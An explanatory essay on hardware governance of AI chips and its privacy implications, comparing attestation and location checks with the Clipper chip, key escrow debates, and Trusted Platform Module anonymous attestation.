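# Hardware governance of AI chips and the privacy of the people who use them

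## What chips are asked to prove, and to whom

Hardware governance of AI chips uses features built into the chips, or into the machines around them, to check whether people follow rules about computing and sometimes to enforce those rules. An AI chip is a processor made for the arithmetic of machine learning, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre with thousands of others. The rules come mainly from governments. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and smugglers have since moved chips there through shell companies. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Both rules depend on facts that a regulator can't easily see, such as where a chip is or how much work it did last month. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance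 of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British arrangements for AI developers and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures.

Chips attract this attention because nobody can copy them for free and few firms can make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule confined to those chips would leave nearly every phone, laptop and car unaffected. But those few chips handle the questions and documents of a great many people, so a way to get data out of one, or to control it from outside, can affect people who have never bought a GPU.

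### From the designer to the person asking a question

Nvidia designs the circuit for its GPUs and writes the firmware, the low-level software that runs first when a chip gets power. TSMC manufactures the chip. At some point, someone also has to give each chip its own secret key. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a research company in the cryptocurrency industry, counts as many as ten parties that may then have access to the chip during packaging and testing, before it reaches a buyer.

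The company that buys an AI chip is often not the one that will run it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among the firm's direct customers. One of these companies builds the GPU into a server and sells the server to an *operator*, the company that owns or runs the machines, such as a cloud provider. The operator rents capacity to a *tenant*, which runs its own code and data on hardware it may never see. Many AI model makers are tenants in this sense. Tenants have customers too, so the last person in the chain may be someone asking a phone about a rash. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia announced that its GPUs now run models for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an Apple device. The GPUs run in a mode meant to keep the data confidential. *End user* covers everyone whose data or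 activity passes through the chip: the operator, the tenant and the person using the phone.

These parties have different things to lose. Nvidia could lose design secrets, and it could lose foreign buyers if they come to distrust the chip. The factory and the packaging firms have less at stake in what the chip does later, but they handle it early, which makes them a good place to plant a flaw. A distributor in a country that smugglers favour could lose its trade if the US government tightened the rules for the whole country. The operator mainly worries about being able to work at all. If a tamper sensor raised one false alarm per chip every three years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about nine false alarms a day.

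The tenant has the most worth stealing: its code, its training data, and its model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief who copied them could run it. Even the size of a training run is a trade secret. The tenant's customers have their prompts to protect, along with any personal data in them. Governments and armies are end users too, and O'Gara and colleagues expect them to guard details of their AI work more closely than anyone else.

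### What a regulator might want to learn

The first two things a chip may have to prove are its identity and its location. For identity, Ansari describes registries that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction. For location, a server at a known place can send the chip a message, time the signed reply, and calculate the farthest away the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari rates registries and the software version of this location check as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research.

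It is hard to establish how much a chip has computed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but engineers put them there for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset counters of this kind. A meter that the chip's owner can't tamper with would take substantial development work. One chip's total is also only a small part of a training run that uses thousands of chips, so the regulator needs to know which chips worked together. Otherwise a developer can report only some of them.

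The number of operations doesn't show what type of work a chip is doing, because a climate simulation and a language model can use the same number. Identifying the type of work may not require looking at the code. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested such classifiers against a tenant who disguises the work. More specific questions, such as whether the training data included a forbidden dataset, still cannot be answered without direct access to the tenant's code or data.

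The last item on the regulator's list is a *usage licence*, a signed permission that a chip must hold to run, or to run at full speed, for a set time or amount of work. Unlike the other items, which send information out of the machine, a licence controls the machine from outside, and this raises different concerns.

### One exchange between a chip and a verifier

These answers are of little use if the operator can forge them. The usual remedy is *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or state, which a remote party can check. Attestation requires two pieces of cryptography.

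A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns the file, whatever its size, into a string of fixed length. Change one letter and the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The network processor in Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, for instance, carries 384-bit hashes of its firmware. (A hash does not hide a file from people who already have a copy. They can hash their copy and compare. That is how a verifier recognises firmware, and it is also how anyone with a well-known dataset could recognise that a tenant had trained on it.)

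A *digital signature* shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature *s* from a message *m* and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check *s* against *m*, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that *m*. The public key doesn't help anyone make new signatures.

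The *root of trust* is the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys, and all the chip's other security claims depend on it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference text from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describe how a machine builds trust from the bottom layer up as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, by taking a hash of it before starting it. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. A layer can't rewrite the measurement that the layer below recorded of it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier typically has to take someone else's word for it, which for a commercial GPU means the manufacturer's.

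Suppose a company that analyses medical scans has rented the GPU. Before it sends any patient records, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

1. The verifier, which is a program the company runs or a service it trusts, picks a long random number and sends it to the chip. Engineers call this number a *nonce*. The service in Nvidia's *Attest GPU V2* takes one of 64 hexadecimal characters, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different values.
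2. The chip gathers the hashes of its firmware and settings, puts the nonce beside them, and signs the whole lot with its private key.
3. Back go the hashes, the nonce, the signature and a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches, with a signature of its own, that this public key belongs to a real chip.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent a moment ago.
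5. It compares the hashes with the official "golden" values, which in Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* come from a service that Nvidia itself runs, and passes or fails the chip.

Each request includes a new nonce because signatures don't expire. An operator could record an honest reply in March, load doctored firmware in April, and replay the recording whenever anybody asked. Every hash and signature in it would be valid, but the verifier would reject it because it contained the number from March. The chance of the verifier picking the same number twice is negligible.

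Who creates the nonce also matters. In IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, the party relying on the answer may create the nonce itself or read it afterwards in the verifier's result. A company that does neither has to trust the verifier that the reply is fresh. The result format in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes the nonce, along with the overall pass or fail and the state of the certificates, so a customer can check that the reply is fresh. None of those fields can hold a patient's scan. But if a chip signs every reply with the same key, anyone who collects two replies can tell that they came from the same chip, a property cryptographers call *linkability*.

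In the example, the exchange protects the tenant against a careless or dishonest operator. The same messages would let a government check up on the tenant if it were the one asking. O'Gara and colleagues point out that work on chip security has historically had the user's privacy as a major aim and assumed an outside attacker, whereas governance treats the user as a possible attacker, one with physical access to the machine and unlimited time. Present hardware is weak against such an attacker. *Trusted execution environments* are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists two serious limits of current ones: they are not secure against physical attack, and their attestation rests on trust in the chip maker. An owner who extracts the private key can load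 it into another device, which can then answer from anywhere as if it were the chip. Even a secure key doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the meter whose readings it signs, because the signed reading will be false.

### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A *zero-knowledge proof* could, in principle, reveal even less to a regulator. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The textbook illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Ana can see the colours, but Ben is colour-blind and suspects that the balls are the same. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then brings them out again, and Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, she could only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time and a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one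 in a million, of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

He learns nothing else because he did the swapping and therefore knew before each answer what a truthful one would be. He could have written the entire record of the game without Ana, so it can't contain any of her secrets.

A chip could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, while keeping the true total, the data and the model private. This would suit a regulator well, but Ansari cites work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who judged such proofs too inefficient at the scale of AI training. Trusted execution environments appeal in large part because they are faster. Most designs that engineers could build soon therefore require trust in a piece of hardware, which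 a zero-knowledge proof would not. Even with more efficient proofs, somebody would still need a count from the chips, because a proof about a declared training run can't show that there was no undeclared one.

### The CNAS claim, and four meanings of "backdoor"

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, thinks hardware governance can be safe for the people who use the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), its report on the subject, says that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors'" and proposes two other tools. With *verification*, the user makes a claim about what the chip did, and a trusted execution environment backs it up without exposing sensitive data. With *operating licences*, the chip works only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a key. They can withhold the key from an owner who broke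 an export agreement or who refuses a verification that the law requires.

CNAS repeated the claim that December, this time for "well-designed" mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended following the model of Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on an iPhone, and avoiding that of the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with built-in government access. CNAS also acknowledged that commercial hardware couldn't yet resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix that.

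This is a claim that a good design is possible, so one working example would prove it and no number of bad designs would disprove it. The words "secret" and "insecure" also make it easier to defend. Monitoring that everybody knows about isn't secret, and a back door that only the intended people have opened so far doesn't seem insecure. It seems fairer to test a mechanism by what it lets people do, whatever they call it.

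Strictly speaking, a *backdoor* is a way into a device that bypasses its normal protections and that its user does not control. In public debate, people use the word for at least four dangers, and a remedy for one may not address another.

The privacy risk most people think of first is somebody reading content, such as a prompt, a patient's record or a model's weights. How close a governance mechanism comes to doing this depends on how much data it needs access to, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as unsettled. A secure processor that classifies workloads might need only the performance counters, or it might need to read the memory where the tenant's program keeps its data, in which case it could leak more.

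Information can also leak through power, timing or traffic rather than the intended output. Such a leak is called a *side channel*, and Ansari lists power and timing analysis among the known weaknesses of trusted execution environments. The workload classifier that scored 95% is itself a side channel, used for governance. A competitor who obtained its readings would learn, as a regulator would, that a firm has started a big training run. O'Gara and colleagues worry that such leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race harder.

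Whoever can withhold a licence can remotely stop the medical company's work without seeing any of its scans. CNAS denies that its licensing scheme implies an "at-will remote shutdown capability" and suggests that issuing a licence could require several parties to agree. But the design it sketched in January also has a security module that blocks any chip without up-to-date firmware, so users have "no choice but to update" when someone finds a flaw. Requiring updates is good security practice, although it also lets whoever signs them influence what every chip does from then on.

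An agency may collect data for a good reason, and someone may use it for a different purpose years later. A list of chip locations drawn up to catch smugglers also shows who is building AI and where. CNAS presents this kind of flexibility as an advantage, because governments could mandate the features without using them immediately, then respond quickly when new threats appear. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much one trusts future governments. O'Gara and colleagues propose legal limits on who may see what, with reviews at least once a year. They also observe that authoritarian states already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add. That is a fair point about those states, but it applies less to a tenant in a country that has neither.

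The CNAS sentence clearly covers reading content. It covers remote control only if a licence counts as a back door, and it does not address side channels or later use.

### Five questions for every mechanism

Asking the same five questions about each mechanism, from the Clipper chip to the newest proposals, is more useful than arguing about whether it counts as a "backdoor", because those arguments tend to go in circles.

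1. What leaves the chip? It could be a pass or fail, a distance, a monthly total, or a power reading every second. What an observer can infer counts along with what the message states.
2. Who receives it? This includes anyone who could later compel the recipient to hand it over, or break in. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a body with this much access becomes a target even if it never abuses the access itself.
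3. Who can change the mechanism? A modest design with a remote update path stays modest until the next update. One proposed safeguard is a chip that rejects any change to its governance functions unless several countries have approved it.
4. What would one stolen key open? The key inside a single GPU lets a thief impersonate that GPU. The key with which an authority signs licences lets a thief print licences for every chip that recognises it, and if the chips hold the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify, there is no obvious way to make them stop.
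5. What can an outsider check, without taking the vendor's or the government's word for it?

The last of these is probably the hardest to answer well. A vendor can publish the code of a mechanism, but O'Gara and colleagues expect chip designers to resist publishing much about the underlying hardware because they fear theft and circumvention. Even a published design doesn't prove that the installed chip matches it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check that a finished chip matches what its designers intended, from design through manufacture, and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. As chips grow more complex, planted circuits become harder to find. Ansari suggests accepting less than certainty and aiming, as nuclear inspectors do, for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence. That would help a regulator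 who suspects the owner, but it would be much less useful to an owner who suspects the manufacturer, because a flaw present from the start would leave no sign of later tampering.

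## The Clipper chip and keys held for the government

CNAS named the Clipper chip as the model to avoid, and Nvidia, which opposes much of what CNAS wants, also cites it as a warning. The US government designed the chip in the early 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while leaving police a way to listen. It relied on *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of a secret key and hands it over under certain conditions.

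Cheap encryption was reaching the market, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the Clinton administration saw three options. It could do nothing and risk losing its wiretaps. It could promote weak encryption, which would also leave businesses and private people exposed to everybody else. Or it could offer strong encryption with a spare key held for the government, an arrangement known as key escrow. In Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Stewart Baker, then the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), recalled that Vice President Al Gore found escrow elegant and thought everything else required unsatisfying compromises.

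The government announced its choice on 16 April 1993. In the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), President Clinton told the Attorney General to ask manufacturers to install the chip, and promised that police access to the keys would "not be concealed from the American public". This is a problem for the CNAS formula of no "secret monitoring" and no "insecure" back doors. Clipper's designers could have claimed to meet it, because the listening scheme was public policy and they believed it was secure.

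### How the chip worked

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, is the fullest public description of the Clipper system. Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning had reviewed the cipher for the government, so neither was a neutral observer. The first product to use the chip was an AT&T device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. When the caller pressed a button, the devices at the two ends agreed on a new 80-bit *session key* for that call, and their chips used it to scramble the conversation.

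The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept its workings secret. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for the government's existing standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many to try.

A company called Mykotronx programmed each chip in a secure facility, with officers from both key-holding agencies in the room. The chip received a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit *unit key* of its own, and an 80-bit *family key* that was the same in every Clipper chip. The programmers' equipment also split the unit key into two components:

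unit key = component A ⊕ component B

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. One component alone reveals nothing about the unit key, because each possible unit key corresponds to exactly one value of the other component. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, held one component, and the Treasury held the other. At first, both agencies kept their components on floppy disks in safes.

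With every call, the chip also sent a 128-bit *law enforcement access field*. It had three parts:

- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- an authenticator, a check value meant to reveal tampering (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted all three together with the family key. The receiving telephone couldn't extract the session key from this field and didn't need to, since it already had the key. The field was there for the police, who would use it as follows:

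1. They obtain legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and intercept the call.
2. A special decryption machine opens the access field with the family key and reads the serial number.
3. They send the serial number to both agencies and certify that they have legal authority.
4. Officers from the agencies bring the two components, and the machine combines them into the unit key.
5. The unit key unlocks the session key, which unlocks both sides of the conversation.
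6. They erase the unit key from the machine by the time the authorisation runs out.

Clipper does better than its reputation suggests on some of the five questions in the previous section. Neither agency could decrypt a call alone. Nobody could change the chip remotely, because NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required that engineers be able to enter its keys only once. Modern chips with updatable firmware don't provide that assurance.

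Clipper does worse at limiting what a stolen key would expose. The unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip, so whoever obtained it could read any recorded past call from that telephone and every later one. Step 6 was a rule for the police that the chip did not enforce. Clipper also had the linkability problem, because anyone with only the family key could read serial numbers and tell that two calls came from the same telephone, without asking either agency for anything.

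### Why it failed

NIST asked for comments and received them from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the companies and individuals opposed the chip. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so they were not a random sample of public opinion. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) contains NIST's replies to the objections, several of which have come back in the argument over AI chips.

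Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher, Skipjack. NIST answered that it had to stay secret because otherwise anyone could build a device that used it without the escrow. To reassure people, the government had shown Skipjack to five outside experts, who found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor. EPIC, a privacy group, describes that review as a way to gain support for the chip. The experts may well have been right, but others could not check their finding while the cipher was secret. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced that the NSA was releasing the cipher publicly to help industry make affordable security products.

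Foreign buyers had even less reason to trust the Clipper chip, because two US agencies would hold the keys to their telephones. Eight industry organisations told NIST that the standard would hurt American firms abroad. NIST replied that the firms remained free to make and sell other encryption products.

One industry organisation pointed out that engineers could prevent a disclosed unit key from opening everything. NIST replied that the first chip had no technical controls for this but that later designs could add some. Asked about physical attacks, NIST estimated one to four years of protection against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. No theft from the store of keys ever became public, but so few telephones were in use that the store held little of value to a thief.

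The design didn't serve the police reliably either. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs found that the access field was too weakly protected to stop a determined user from defeating the escrow (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). That July, Gore wrote Representative Maria Cantwell a letter that EFF (1994) read as a retreat. EFF thought Clipper might keep a small place in telephone security but had no future in the digital world. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices. Some had no Clipper chip, and the Clipper-only model went mainly to the government.

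Officials kept pushing other forms of key escrow for several years. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the deciding factor in the officials' giving up was industry's argument that escrow would curtail the global growth of American technology companies. They interviewed only about a dozen people, more than twenty years after the events, and warn that former officials and activists may have been defending their own records. Free encryption software was also spreading, and courts were beginning to rule against the export controls that the policy relied on. Still, the commercial explanation fits what happened to the telephones.

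### "Keys Under Doormats" and the reply

The argument returned in 2014 and 2015, when police in the United States and Britain complained that encryption on phones and messaging apps was locking them out. In response, fifteen computer scientists and security experts argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) against any general requirement to build in access for the authorities. One of them, Daniel Weitzner, explained the title in MIT News (*Whether "backdoor" or "front-door," government access imperils your data, experts say*, 2015), saying that a key under the mat is convenient, but anyone can use it to walk in.

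Critics had three main technical objections to key escrow. First, good systems now use *forward secrecy*, which means they make a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Escrow requires somebody to keep a key that can decrypt those messages. Second, access mechanisms make software more complicated, and each new feature can interact badly with others. They are also harder than usual to test because they have to work without the target noticing. Third, the keys attract thieves wherever they are stored.

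A security engineer would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues thought the police's need for speed would make this impractical. The Clipper plans give some support to that worry. In a later version described by Denning and Smid, the agencies would send their key components over electronic links instead of carrying disks. The goal was to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request.

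James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected the word "backdoor". He wanted a front door, with clear law and court orders, and he thought it safer to design interception into a product from the start than to add it later. David Cameron, the British prime minister, said the country should not allow any means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. They had a serious point, because a judge can authorise the search of a house, and it isn't obvious why a telephone should be beyond the reach of any court.

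Abelson and colleagues don't dispute that lawful surveillance can be legitimate, but they argue that nobody knows how to provide this kind of access without exposing everyone else. They also recall that in 1992 the FBI warned that no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible within three years, which did not happen. That failed forecast is a good reason to discount later warnings, though it could still come true once phones encrypt everything by default. The paper doesn't measure what investigators lose, and it doesn't test a particular design because the FBI had not offered one.

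The best evidence in "Keys Under Doormats" that outsiders can exploit access built for governments is a case from Greece. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-access interface in a Vodafone telephone switch to wiretap about a hundred senior members of the government, including the prime minister.

### Juniper and the telephone companies

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls needed unpredictable random numbers to encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper had used Dual EC, a random number generator from the NSA with a known weakness. Whoever chose one of its constants could also keep a secret that made its output predictable. In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's constant, and whoever held the secret behind the new one could read customers' encrypted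 traffic.

The Juniper case is imperfect evidence against legal access, because no law required the company to use Dual EC and nobody has shown publicly that anyone held a secret to the original constant. But it does show how little an intruder may have to alter when a product already contains a component that can serve as a back door. Juniper didn't notice for about three years that the constant had changed, and its customers went on using the same firewalls.

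The second case involves access that the law did require. A 1994 US statute requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered law-enforcement requests. The agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so the case doesn't prove that the requirement caused the breach. But it supports the prediction about concentrated targets, since a foreign intelligence service would want to know whom the FBI is watching. Abelson and colleagues had already described Chinese hackers going after Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for that reason.

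### Is a location check another Clipper?

Nvidia's security chief drew the comparison in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post denying that the company's chips contained any of the three. He wrote that Clipper created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. Both criticisms of Clipper are reasonable, but the post is mainly an argument against remote shutdown. Clipper let the police listen to calls but not switch off the phone. The flaw found in 1994 threatened the government's access rather than the privacy of calls, so for chip governance it is mostly a warning about users getting around the controls.

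The largest difference between Clipper and checks on AI chips is that Clipper existed to give the government access to content. A location check needs only a signed reply and a time measurement, and neither contains a prompt or a model's weights. Checks on computing vary more in the data they need, and one that had to read a tenant's memory would be much closer to Clipper.

This difference also affects which keys must be stored. To decrypt a call, the police needed a copy of a secret key inside the telephone, so somebody had to store copies. A verifier needs only the chip's public key, so there is no store of secrets to steal. A thief with one chip's private key could still impersonate that chip, but couldn't decrypt old data with the key if the chip uses it only for signing. The forward-secrecy objection therefore mostly doesn't apply. The difficulty of testing a mechanism that must stay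 hidden from its target mostly disappears too, because the operator can know about every location check and log it.

The objection to central keys still applies in a different form. Someone who stole the manufacturer's certificate key could vouch for chips that don't exist. A stolen firmware-signing key would be worse, because the thief could sign malicious firmware that might read whatever data the chip handles. Chip makers already hold such keys, so a location check doesn't create this danger, but it might give a government a new reason to ask for a firmware update. The list of chip locations would also be a target, for much the same reason the list of wiretaps was.

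Clipper's problem with secrecy applies only partly to AI chips. Clipper's designers needed a secret cipher to stop people from building compatible telephones without escrow. A location check can use a published protocol, because its security depends on the chip's private key. Outsiders would still have trouble confirming that the hardware matches the published design. A review by a few experts with security clearances would probably persuade foreign customers no better than the one in 1993 did.

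Foreign buyers have almost the same reasons to distrust location checks on AI chips as they had to distrust Clipper, and their distrust may be stronger this time. Clipper was a voluntary product for Americans that exporters hoped to sell abroad, whereas location checks on exported AI chips are aimed at foreign buyers. Those buyers have fewer alternatives than someone shopping for a telephone did in 1994, so Nvidia might not lose many sales at first. It could lose more later if governments that dislike being checked fund their own chips.

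## The Trusted Platform Module and anonymous attestation

Anyone with Clipper's family key could tell that two calls came from the same telephone. In January 1999 Intel announced that its next desktop processor, the Pentium III, would have a serial number readable without a key. Shimpi (1999), in *Intel Pentium III*, quotes Intel's explanation that the factory programmed the number into the silicon. By default, the chip would send the number to any website that requested it.

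Intel said in a statement printed by The Register (2000) that companies could use the serial number to keep track of their computers, and that shoppers could combine it with a password for extra security. But strangers could also use it to track those computers. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, a spokesman for the group compared it to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. Gladman (1999) warned in *The Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number* that somebody could collect the numbers on a large scale and match them to identities, which might expose people who wrote under a pseudonym for their own safety. The number contained no information about its user, so the dispute was purely about linkability.

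Privacy groups called for a boycott, with a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Within hours, Intel agreed to ship the chip with the number switched off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. The argument continued because the switch was software. The privacy group EPIC drafted a request for a federal recall of the chip, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip*. By mid-February, privacy groups were accusing Intel of misleading the public about the change, CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported.

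The number would also have been poor evidence, because software read and reported it, and software could be written to report a different one. Attestation fixes this with a signature, and Intel was already working on attestation.

### The computer's owner as the adversary

Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, wrote that Intel had planned since the mid-1990s to build attestation into its main processors, with the serial number as a first step. The public reaction seems to have made Intel pause and form a consortium with Microsoft and others, which became the Trusted Computing Group. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, fiercely opposed the project, so his account of its motives calls for some caution. The group's main product was the *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small chip on the motherboard that holds keys, records hashes of the software as the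 computer starts, and signs statements about those hashes. IBM was selling laptops with a TPM by May 2002.

Anderson expected the TPM to move control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He thought software companies could lock documents so that only their own programs opened them, and courts could order a file deleted wherever it had spread. He told a meeting in Berlin that a future American president might have one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all of China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He admitted that this was a slight exaggeration.

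Seth Schoen of EFF made a narrower case in *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), and it has held up better. He dismissed some popular fears, because the design didn't stop people from running any program they liked and contained no mechanism for spying. But he objected to remote attestation. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers with a different one had it identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would make that lie impossible, so a bank, or anyone else with enough market power, could dictate what people ran on their own machines.

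The designers replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline a request or turn the TPM off. Schoen thought this mattered little if declining meant losing access to the bank. The Trusted Computing Group seems to have seen some of the danger, because EFF (2004) noted that the group's own design principles mentioned both a shift in the balance of power and threats to competition. Anderson reports a better reply from Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham argued that it's sometimes right to constrain the user. For example, a car buyer is better off if the seller can't wind back the odometer.

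Schoen proposed a compromise called *Owner Override*, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it sign a false statement about its software. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal intruders, but nobody could use it against the owner. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea. He acknowledged that it would rule out any use that requires trusting a remote computer without trusting its owner.

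Export control is such a use. A smuggler could make a chip with Owner Override certify anything, so anyone who wants AI chips to prove things to a government has to accept the feature EFF disliked most, attestation that the owner cannot override. This is easier to defend when the owner is a company that bought data-centre hardware under an export agreement than when it is a person with a laptop. It still takes power away from the owner, and cryptography cannot change that, but it could address the complaint about the Pentium III, that a machine had to identify itself.

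### An intermediary with a list

Every TPM has a permanent pair of keys called its *endorsement key*. If a TPM signed every attestation with the private half, verifiers could link those attestations to each other, as they could for an Nvidia GPU, since each GPU has its own key. Giving every TPM the same key would make them indistinguishable. But if anyone extracted and published that key, verifiers could no longer tell a real TPM from a fake.

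The Trusted Computing Group first chose to use an intermediary called a *privacy certification authority*. The TPM makes a new key pair and sends the public half to the intermediary, using its endorsement key to show that it is genuine. The intermediary checks that the endorsement key is on its list of valid TPMs and issues a certificate for the new key. The verifier sees only the new key and its certificate. If the TPM uses a different key pair next time, the verifier can't tell that both attestations came from the same TPM.

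The intermediary can identify a TPM from its certificate, since it knows which TPM asked for each one. Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that if the intermediary works with the verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify every TPM. The intermediary also has to be online whenever a TPM needs a new certificate, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. One organisation held the whole record, whereas Clipper's designers had divided their secrets between two agencies.

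### Signing a number without seeing it

In 2004, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published *direct anonymous attestation* (DAA), a scheme that does not need the intermediary. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. The chip gets a credential from an *issuer* once and can then attest to any number of verifiers without the issuer's help. For AI chips, the issuer might be the manufacturer or a licensing office.

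The issuer publishes four large numbers, *n*, *R*, *S* and *Z*. It alone knows the two primes that multiply to give *n*. In the formulas, "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. (The real scheme handles the chip's secret in two halves to save computing time, which makes no difference to the idea.)

1. The chip picks a secret number *f* and a random mask *v*′, and sends the issuer *U* = *R*^*f* · *S*^*v*′ mod *n*. The mask hides *f*, because *U* could have come from any other secret with a different mask. The chip also proves that it knows both numbers.
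2. The issuer checks that *U* came from a genuine chip. It encrypts a random number so that only the holder of that chip's endorsement key can read it, and the chip sends back a hash of *U* combined with that number.
3. The issuer picks a prime *e* and a random number *v*″, and computes *A* = (*Z* / (*U* · *S*^*v*″))^(1/*e*) mod *n*. Nobody knows a practical way to take such a root without the two primes.
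4. The chip adds the two masks, *v* = *v*′ + *v*″. It now holds three numbers *A*, *e* and *v* for which

*A*^*e* · *R*^*f* · *S*^*v* = *Z* mod *n*

These three numbers are the issuer's signature on *f*, which the issuer has never seen. The chip can't show them to a verifier unchanged, because the issuer would recognise *A*. So for each attestation the chip picks a new random number *w* and replaces *A* with *A* · *S*^(−*w*) and *v* with *v* + *ew*. The changes cancel out, so the equation still holds. The issuer also has to prove that it formed *A* properly. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008) explains that a malformed *A* could carry a mark that remains after these changes.

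The chip then proves in zero knowledge that it knows values of *e*, *v* and *f* that satisfy the equation. The method extends a simpler one by C. P. Schnorr. Suppose Ana wants to prove that she knows the *x* in *y* = *g*^*x*. She picks a random *r* and sends Ben *t* = *g*^*r*. Ben replies with a random number *c*. Ana sends *s* = *r* − *cx*, and Ben checks that *t* = *g*^*s* · *y*^*c*, which holds because the *cx* terms in the exponents cancel. If Ana didn't know *x*, she could prepare a valid answer for only one value of *c*, so with a *c* of *k* bits she would have a 1 in 2^*k* chance of passing. Ben learns nothing about *x* because the random *r* hides it.

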